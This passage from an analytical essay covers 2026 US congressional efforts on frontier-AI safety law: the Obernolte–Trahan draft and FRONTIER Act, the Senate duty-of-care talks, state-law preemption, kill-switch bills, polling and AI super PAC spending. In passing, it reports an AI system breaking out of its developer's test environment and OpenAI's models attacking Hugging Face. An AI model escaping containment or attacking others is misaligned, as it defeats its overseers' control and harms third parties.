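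The stricter SB 53 that OpenAI requested in August would close part of this gap. The attack probably did more than the law to change the company's position, but the law made the request easier to act on. California already had a reporting system and an office to receive the reports, so legislators could widen a definition instead of starting again with a new bill.

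## Can the two camps agree on a federal law?

California, New York and Illinois each wrote a safety law for frontier models. In 2026 members of Congress tried to settle whether a federal statute should regulate the safety of these models instead, and what the states would give up if it did. Two House members published a draft in June and a narrower bill in July. Three senators held separate talks that reached a critical point in September, and in November one of the House sponsors rewrote her proposal. Neither chamber had passed any of these proposals by 4 December.

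### The June draft

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. In an accompanying article they argued that a lasting AI policy had to be "written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

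For the safety-first camp, the draft went well beyond California's SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety plan and, before each release, disclose which risks they had assessed and what they found. They would also have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems, Broadband Breakfast reports. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

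The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the scheme. CAISI is a Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. State attorneys general could see the companies' non-public reports and bring their own cases, so enforcement would not depend on one administration.

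In return, the capability-first camp would get a three-year freeze on state laws that specifically regulate how developers build models. Trahan's office said the draft would turn SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into national standards. Two other California laws would lose force with less to replace them. AB 2013 makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, but the draft would require transparency only from frontier developers. SB 942 requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. The draft would displace part of that law and ask a federal agency to write voluntary standards instead. Start-ups and open-source developers would gain most from the loss of AB 2013, while the people who lost access to its disclosures would mostly be outside both camps.

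Trahan's office defended the three-year limit on preemption as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. Because the audit and transparency rules would expire at the same time, neither camp could keep its half of the bargain after the other's lapsed. The time limit offered no protection against an administration that did not enforce the rules.

The draft had uncertain support from both parties' leaders. House Democratic leaders were preparing their own AI agenda for the midterms, and the White House had not taken a position. Safety groups, unions and state legislators attacked the freeze within days.

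### Preemption in exchange for child safety

Meanwhile, Senator Marsha Blackburn was leading talks on a different trade. Biometric Update describes a package that could have combined preemption with three bills. The Kids Online Safety Act would place new duties on platforms that minors use, the App Store Accountability Act would require app stores to do more to check ages, and the NO FAKES Act deals with digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

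Blackburn's office said the package would displace only state AI laws on the subjects it covered. If so, it would have left SB 53 largely intact, since none of the three bills concerns catastrophic risk. The AI industry would have accepted new duties towards children and performers without getting rid of the state laws that frontier developers had fought hardest.

Each extra bill also brought its own opponents. Some Democrats and privacy advocates objected that age checks require companies to collect sensitive data. House Republicans were working on a separate children's package that would probably leave out the duties and age checks in Blackburn's. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants preemption, asked Congress to pass it without the children's bills, which it said were flawed. Several White House offices reportedly told child-safety groups that they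 supported the bills, but an official said the administration had no formal position.

Linking the two issues was harder here because several groups whose votes or goodwill the deal needed cared strongly about both and disliked one half of the deal. The children's bill was also an unreliable way to pass the deal. As late as September, the Associated Press noted in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Business Standard, 2026) that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had repeatedly stalled.

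### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan addressed some of the criticism of their draft in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. In a statement released by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the four, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment and argued that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

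The main concession was to narrow preemption to risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so California's training-data law would probably survive. The clause bars only "new substantive obligations", which suggests that existing state duties would stay in force. However, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

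The duties rise with a developer's size:

| Developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of compliance with it |
| Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough |

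The verifier provides an outside judgement of the quality of a company's promises, which SB 53 lacks. It assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That suits the capability-first camp, because a developer can argue that very large benefits justify a considerable risk. A company that spends billions and sells almost nothing, as Safe Superintelligence plans to do, would avoid both higher tiers.

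Bullock had asked what would happen under the June draft to a developer that ignored its auditor. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a verifier to report at least every six months, and the developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any faults. The verifier has seven more days to judge that answer, and the developer must pass the judgement on to the government. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It can lose its licence if the models it checked prove unsafe, unless it had found the fault and recommended an adequate fix. Injured people could sue it only for wilful misconduct, so the risk of losing its licence would be the main deterrent to leniency.

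The Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final order, and could renew a final order only after a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

Developers would also gain from this, because the bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model, without a hearing of this kind. Officials might still avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as ordinary trade policy.

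In other respects the July bill gave safety advocates less than the June draft did. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that Obernolte and Trahan had dropped the draft's industry-wide protection for whistleblowers. Employees could report an incident to the government through a confidential channel open to the public, but nothing in the bill would stop their employer from dismissing them. The official in charge could raise the thresholds for computing power and revenue but not lower them. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

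The official summary also gives no expiry date for preemption. If preemption were permanent, the safety-first camp would risk the federal rules being weakened later, with no date set for the states to regain their powers. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive review. If a court struck down the safety duties but left the preemption clause in place, the safety-first camp would get the outcome it likes least.

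Safety groups still received the bill more warmly than the draft. In a release on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI softened its "generational mistake" criticism of June but still objected to preemption and the missing whistleblower provisions. Seven weeks of criticism had therefore brought real changes to the text. But the bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's September record showed no further action by either.

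### The Senate talks

The senators who tried next had more control over the timetable. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, decides which bills the Senate takes up, and Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee would normally have to approve the bill first. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, had already steered an AI accountability bill through committee with Thune in the previous Congress, and the new text built on it, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the new bill the following week.

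They were discussing a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Reuters, in a report that CNA carried on 11 September, described a duty to design the most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. California's legislature had passed a similar standard in SB 1047 but left it out of SB 53. Two Republicans with good reason to favour light rules were therefore considering a standard stricter in principle than the state law their allies complained about. How strict it would be in practice depended on the meaning of "reasonable", which the senators had not publicly defined.

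To enforce the duty, the Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer for evidence of its precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The government could also block a release, subject to challenge in federal court, but the negotiators had not settled how far that power would reach. In exchange, states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

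This trade depended on the list of risks. Cruz publicly described the bill as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar spoke of the "greatest risks posed by AI models", which could include cyberattacks and loss of control. The longer the list, the more dangers the duty of care would cover and the more state law the bill would displace. States would remain free to legislate on risks left off the list. Neither camp could get one list for safety duties and a different one for preemption without the other camp noticing.

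*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, made her objections public on 9 September. She had given the negotiators feedback but was not one of them. She opposed a light-touch approach and opposed displacing state laws with a federal standard that was too weak. On the Senate floor six days later, she asked for "strong federal standards", independent testing and "real safeguards". Her position does not rule out preemption in principle, since she objected to the terms, much as Bullock had in July.

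In committee, Cruz did not need the support of the Democrats' lead senator on the subject, since Republicans had the votes to approve a bill. But the full Senate would require at least seven Democratic votes, and other Democrats would hesitate to overrule her.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He said this frustrated him.

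The most likely cause is that they had disagreed all month about who would test the models, how far the government could go in blocking one, and which state laws the federal law would override. Time was also short, because in the weeks before the vote the House planned to sit for only one week and the Senate for three.

Republican leaders gave the negotiators little reason to rush. President Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could "self-regulate". John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, did not expect a bill to be ready for a vote, and Thune himself was unsure whether his own bill would gain traction. Any senator who made a painful concession in September would have made it for a bill that Trump had suggested he would not sign.

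Other members had meanwhile proposed narrower measures. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers, including loss of control. In the House, Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, also wanted a kill switch, but his bill would have let the companies control it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, objected that an open-ended rule could cover search engines and medical software. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence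 instead, and Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. The exchange does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

### Trahan's floor

After the midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The revision would make the Act a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

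His hesitation makes sense because, in the earlier example with invented figures, a federal floor left the capability-first camp worse off than no law. The real revision may be worth somewhat more to that camp because it would still override weaker state laws, and the July bill's limits on emergency orders would help if Trahan keeps them.

Judging which law protects more could be hard. New York, for instance, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and caps a first fine at $1 million, whereas the July bill would fine developers by the day. A court comparing the laws clause by clause might keep New York's deadline and discard its penalty, while a court comparing them as a whole would have to choose one law. Until judges settled such questions, companies would probably have to comply with both.

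An economist at the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an industry lobbying group, estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Most of those laws could not have concerned frontier safety, because only a few states have acted on it, so either version of the FRONTIER Act would deliver at most a small part of the uniformity that the estimate assumes.

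At a panel on 1 December, the positions were closer than the texts suggest. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC accepted that a federal law could set a common standard if it matched the best state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose bill the White House had opposed, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. The July bill divides responsibilities similarly. But Fiefia still opposed broad preemption and a three-year freeze, according to Keith, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

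Other House members were looking for a bipartisan approach too. In November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Beyer also helped found an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members from both parties. If a bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

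### The annual defence bill

The only AI measures with a good chance of reaching a vote in December concerned chips. Members of both parties wanted to use the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy, to limit chip exports to China. Lau and colleagues report that the latest version of one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would stop Chinese customers from buying the most powerful chips or using them remotely, with no end date. The original version, which a House committee passed by 42 votes to 2, would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that, as of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment contained a chip ban but the House's version of the defence bill did not. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding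 restrictions.

These measures are a useful comparison because they need most of the same approvals as a safety bill, though they would not set safety rules for models or displace state AI laws. Chip limits appeal to safety advocates who want to slow the spread of dangerous systems and to members of Congress who mainly want to stay ahead of China. A scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had added urgency. The defence bill also includes a pay rise for service members, which makes it awkward for a president to veto, while the FRONTIER Act had no comparable protection.

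### Whose consent a bill needs

A bill normally starts in committee, where the chair decides whether members will vote on it. In the House, the Speaker and the majority's leaders then decide whether the bill reaches the floor, where it needs a simple majority to pass. Members can force a floor vote if 218 of them sign a petition, but few such petitions succeed because signing one means openly defying a chair or the Speaker.

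In the Senate, a bill without unanimous consent needs 60 votes to end a filibuster, after which a simple majority can pass it. Budget bills can avoid the 60-vote rule, but they must deal mainly with taxes and spending. Both chambers have to approve the same text.

The president can sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The president has ten days to decide. If Congress adjourns for good before then, he can block the bill by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him. A safety bill passed in the last days of December could be blocked this way.

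Lau and colleagues give Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate from January. If every member votes, the hurdles will look like this:

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republican votes needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

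Committee chairs will still have some power to block legislation. Cantwell, who did not take part in the September talks, is in line to lead the Commerce Committee. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee to coordinate work on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen has proposed a joint committee with the House. Some incoming chairs have resisted because they want to keep control of the subject. A new committee could help reconcile their bills, or it could add another group that lawmakers have to satisfy.

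### Disagreement or too many consents?

If disagreement between the camps explains the failure to pass a federal law, negotiators should have been unable to agree on a text. If the number of approvals a bill needs explains it, they should have agreed on a text that a committee chair, a minority of senators or the president then blocked.

The Senate talks fit the first explanation. Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune stopped before they had a bill to filibuster or veto. The 60-vote rule still affected their arguments, because Cruz had to win over Democrats who wanted stronger testing. If a simple majority had been enough, he could have tried to pass a weaker bill with Republican votes alone, though the 2025 moratorium needed only a simple majority and still failed.

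Six House members from both parties agreed on a text in July, and the House has no filibuster. But the text still needed the support of the committees and Speaker Johnson, who did not think companies needed federal rules. The obstacle was a disagreement over policy as well as a matter of getting approval, because Johnson shared the view of those in the capability-first camp who wanted no new duties at all. Obernolte and Trahan had settled their differences with each other without winning over their parties. Once Trahan moved towards her own party's position, she risked losing Obernolte's support.

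President Trump's opposition is the best evidence that a federal law depends on the consent of those who can block it. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for greater government oversight, but Trump still opposed it. According to the Associated Press, House Speaker Mike Johnson had largely deferred to the White House, so Trump's opposition could stop a bill in Congress, well before it reached the president for signature.

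Invented figures can illustrate the difference between needing many consents and facing one reluctant veto player. If a bill needs five consents, each with an 80 percent chance, its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If the president's chance is only 10 percent and the others stay at 80, the total falls to about 4 percent. Removing the need for two of the other consents would then raise it only to about 6 percent, while bringing the president's chance up to 80 would return it to 33. These calculations assume that the decisions are independent, but a president's opposition also makes his party's leaders less willing, which lowers the bill's chance further.

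The number of people who must approve a law therefore explains less than who they are and what they think. Disagreement kept the senators from finishing a bill and kept the House sponsors from winning their leaders' support for theirs. A better-designed trade could have reduced that disagreement, as the move from the June draft to the July bill did for some safety groups, but it could not by itself have persuaded a president who saw no need for a law.

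A Democratic House could pass Trahan's floor in 2027 without Republican votes, and four Republican senators could help it past a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, an override would require seven more Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to vote against him for a bill that leaves the strictest state laws in force.

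## Does waiting strengthen the safety-first side?

The safety groups that rejected the June draft could justify doing so if they thought Congress was likely enough to pass something better later. Since the midterms, they can point to Trahan's revised outline, which would let stricter state laws stand, as a sign that waiting has helped. But the outline is not a law, and the capability-first camp has also been waiting for something better.

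### When both camps expect to win

In the earlier example with invented figures, the safety-first camp values the preemption trade at 6, no federal law at 4, and a federal floor at 8. Let *p* be the camp's estimate of the chance that it gets a floor later, with no federal law otherwise. Waiting is then worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*, so the camp refuses the trade once *p* is above one half. Let *q* be the capability-first camp's estimate of the chance that it gets preemption alone by any route, including Congress. As in the earlier sum about the courts, waiting is worth 3 + 5*q* to that camp, so it refuses a trade worth 5 once *q* is above 0.4.

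Suppose the safety-first camp puts *p*, the chance of a floor, at 0.6, and the capability-first camp puts *q*, the chance of preemption alone, at 0.5. Waiting then looks worth 6.4 to the safety-first camp and 5.5 to the capability-first camp, so both turn down a deal that is better than having no law. At least one estimate must be too high, because the two outcomes can't both happen and their chances add up to more than 1. If the real chances are 0.3 for a floor and 0.2 for preemption alone, and each camp also counts the chance that the other wins, waiting is worth only 4.6 to the safety-first camp and 3.4 to the capability-first camp.

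With these figures, two camps that agreed on the chances of each outcome would never both refuse the trade. The trade is worth 11 to them together, a floor alone or preemption alone is worth 9, and no law is worth 7. Waiting is therefore worth at most 9 to them together, so at least one camp must expect less from waiting than from the trade. If both refuse, at least one of them is too optimistic about what waiting will bring.

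Leicht described this optimism in October 2025, when he wrote that both sides had "a mistaken sense that they can win". A week later he found that safety advocates hoped the tech right would soon fail politically, while people on the tech right asked why they should compromise when they held "all the cards". Transformer's *A deal not worth making* opposed his proposal that month. In December, according to MeriTalk's *AI Civil Rights Act Returns as GOP Weighs Another Moratorium*, Republicans were considering another moratorium on state AI laws, this time in the defence bill. The capability-first camp was still seeking preemption alone, five months after losing by 99 votes to 1.

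The calculations give a law in 2029 the same value as the same law in 2026, which few people in the safety-first camp would accept. If a late floor is worth only 7 to them, *p* must exceed two-thirds before waiting makes sense. People who expect dangerous models soon therefore have the most reason to settle early, unless they think the deal on offer would do nothing about those models.

### What voters worry about

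Most Americans already wanted AI safety rules before any of the incidents of 2026. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a survey of 1,001 registered voters that December, in which eight in ten preferred a careful approach to a fast one. Those voters disagreed about who should regulate AI, the question that divides the camps over preemption. Twenty-eight percent chose the industry itself, 26 percent the states and 24 percent Congress, so neither camp could claim a majority.

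Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports the largest survey from the weeks before the election. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos questioned 4,506 adults online, including 3,526 registered voters, over six days ending on 5 October 2026. The margin of error was 2 points. Among the voters, 57 percent said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54 percent said the same of Congress. Eighty percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

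In that survey, 62 percent of voters also said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. The same month, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos instead asked Americans which dangers carried a high risk, and only a third included human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Concern | What respondents agreed with | Share | Source |
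|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% | Reuters |
| Catastrophe | High risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Hacking | High risk that AI will break into secure systems | 73% | The Pulse of NH |
| Jobs | AI is a threat to American workers | 84% | Reuters |
| Jobs | High risk that many jobs will disappear | 65% | The Pulse of NH |
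| Data centres | There should be limits on building them | 56% | Reuters |

The two figures on catastrophe are compatible, because many people think a disaster is possible without thinking it likely. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how people will vote. It differs by party, from 40 percent among Democrats to 24 percent among Republicans, whereas majorities in both parties saw a high risk of hacking and job losses.

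People were already worried about AI's electricity use before 2026. In an August 2025 poll of 4,446 adults, 61 percent were concerned about it, and 71 percent feared that AI would put too many people permanently out of work, according to Liberal.gr's *Οι Αμερικανοί φοβούνται ότι η AI θα αφανίσει μόνιμα θέσεις εργασίας*. The evidence of concern about children comes more from politicians than from polls. In *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, Bernie Sanders told McQue that people fear for children's mental well-being, as well as for jobs, privacy and democracy.

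*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. MeriTalk says the question covered both AI and data centres, and that 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans gave one of those two answers. If so, the poll can't separate voters angry about their electricity bills from voters afraid that AI will cause human extinction. The economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy all mattered more to voters.

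In TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, researchers describe their August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent of whom opposed data centres in their own communities. Asked why in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but this correlation can't show that data centres changed anyone's vote.

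Opinion also moved most on data centres. Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* reports that a Heatmap poll found the public evenly split on them as late as September 2025. By one count, voters backed restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, though Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes that trackers disagree on the count. By contrast, roughly the same share of voters thought AI could endanger humankind in October 2026 as in August 2025.

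Many people therefore agree with the safety-first camp, but few vote mainly on AI safety. A senator can address much of the public's anger by acting on electricity bills. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate's new majority, named this as one of his priorities for 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

### What the money bought

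Leading the Future had raised $125 million and Public First Action $80 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. NDTV Profit's spending totals for the two networks add up to about $117 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger total may include spending beyond those seats, such as Leading the Future's ads in the Florida governor's race.

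Sledge found that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the networks put into primaries went on a single candidate, Alex Bores, in New York's 12th District. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, observed that Bores was nowhere near the front of a crowded field when Leading the Future first attacked him. Estimates of safety donors' spending range from about $15 million to $19 million, far more than the roughly $8 million spent against him.

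Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who Leicht says was the presumptive nominee from the start. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, Stan reports. The result is weak evidence that the industry's money changed the outcome, and no evidence that Democratic voters in Manhattan wanted lighter rules. Leading the Future did lose some support over the race. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said in October that he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit.

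Both networks then largely stayed out of close races. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that they had put 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. This makes their win rates hard to interpret. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, with two races still uncalled at the time of the count. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. A fund that backed 40 candidates with a 95 percent chance of winning and eight with an even chance would average 42 winners even if its spending changed no votes.

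The losses are just as hard to interpret. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that Brad Carson of Public First took the defeat as proof that supporting data centres "can't help you". But Republicans were losing across the country that night, and most of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost too. Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Texas Republicans, with little success.

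Influence would be clearer in what the winners do. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, now advocates "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, speaks about preserving innovation, which is closer to the group's position. Neither has yet voted on a frontier AI bill in the new Congress. The safety-first camp has made a more definite gain with Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado and will sit in the House. Wiener has already shown that he will make concessions to get a bill signed.

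Legislators may also fear Leading the Future less than they did. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members would be "much more frightened" of angering voters on AI than of pro-AI spending. Jacquez has reason to say this because he wants stricter rules, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said in October that AI money in politics was not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, intends to spend in 2028. It may get more for its money by persuading a few senators to hold up a bill than by trying to win elections.

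### What the incidents and the election changed

The incidents came in the summer and the election in November, which helps separate their effects. The June draft, with its audits and large fines, came before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The Senate talks on a duty of care, which two leading Republicans joined, came after the attack but before the election, when Republicans expected to fight for their majorities. The election therefore cannot explain why those senators were willing to discuss a standard that California had dropped. The incidents and the laboratory heads' calls for regulation probably contributed.

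Waiting is less likely to strengthen the safety-first side through public opinion. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, after the attack and several researchers' public warnings. Fifty-five percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13 percent said it would be bad. The share who thought AI was harming society had risen from 36 to 39 percent in a month, which could be chance. The incidents seem to have swayed companies and legislators more than they swayed voters, most of whom already wanted rules.

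The election also gave Democrats control of the committees from January, a more practical gain. In October, House Democratic committee leaders asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. They could only ask because they were in the minority, but as committee chairs they will be able to issue subpoenas and make executives testify under oath. Maria Cantwell, in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has published a framework with enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would leave state law alone and make developers liable when an AI system causes harm that would be unlawful if a person caused it.

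According to the National Law Review, preemption by Congress has become far less likely. In the example, this removes most of *q*. The courts may still help the capability-first camp, but waiting is now worth little more than 3 to it, so it should be willing to accept a deal worth less than 5.

*p* has risen much less, because a floor needs Trump's signature as well as votes. Suppose the chance of finding 60 senators is 0.5 and the chance that Trump then signs is 0.2. Then *p* is 0.1 and waiting is worth 4.4 to the safety-first camp, still well below the 6 it could get from the original trade. A new deal worth 7 to the safety-first camp and 4 to its opponents would be better than waiting for both camps. On these figures, the midterms strengthened the safety-first camp's case for asking for better terms much more than its case for holding out for a floor.

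Deadlock hurts the safety-first camp less than its opponents, since states can keep passing laws while Congress argues. But some of the camp's members want far more than minimum standards. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced development on the first day of the new Congress. In December, a group named Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If Democratic leaders adopted that demand, the capability-first camp would no longer prefer any available deal to waiting.

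### The forecast and the bet

In October 2025, Leicht predicted that a frontier safety law would become less likely as larger groups took over the politics of AI. He was right that those groups would attract the attention. Data centres and jobs dominated the campaign, and the National Law Review considers children's online safety and chip export controls most likely to become law. But he was too pessimistic about safety measures being pushed aside, since the Democrats best placed to write a bill include audits and incident reports in their plans. Popular anger at the industry seems to have helped get those measures included.

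Leicht's expectations had changed by then. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis*, he predicted that polling after the midterms would persuade both parties that they could not go into another election having done nothing. Nat Purser of AVERI, the AI auditing organisation, told AP in December that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress".

The safety groups had bet that terms would improve, and so far they have. Within eight months the proposals went from a bare moratorium to a bill with paid verifiers, emergency orders and much narrower preemption. But that July bill is still the best text with Republican sponsors. Trahan's floor is one side's preference and becomes an offer only if Obernolte or another Republican agrees to it. AP found no consensus on preemption or on which core ideas could make it into a final bill.

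The safety-first camp probably lost little by refusing the June draft, because even Leicht had not expected it to pass. It could lose more by refusing the next offer, because it cannot count on getting a second bill that the laboratories support and four Republican senators will vote for.

Trump could veto that bill too. Days after the election he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk. Sanders thinks Trump may be persuadable because "he changes his mind every day". Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Claims Journal that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. But waiting for a crisis is unattractive to the safety-first camp, since the law is meant to prevent one.

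Without a crisis or a change of mind, the safety-first camp may have to wait until a new president takes office in January 2029. If Congress had passed Ball's bill at the start of 2026, its three-year bar on state laws would expire that same month.

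## Do brokers change the result?

Two camps can both prefer a deal to no deal and still fail to reach one. They may not know what the other side would accept, or may not want their allies to see them give way first. A broker can help with both problems. In California and the European Union, brokers seem to have influenced what the rules say more than whether rules were adopted. In Congress, the two lawmakers who did most of the brokering in the House have produced a bill, but it has not become law.

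### Why opponents rarely settle

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain long policy disputes. They grouped the many people who try to influence policy on a subject into a few coalitions. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) defines a coalition as a group whose members share certain beliefs and coordinate what they do.

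The framework sorts those beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs concern basic values, such as how far to trust markets or governments, and rarely change. Policy core beliefs apply these values to a whole subject, such as whether a government should be able to block an AI model. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as how soon a developer must report an incident.

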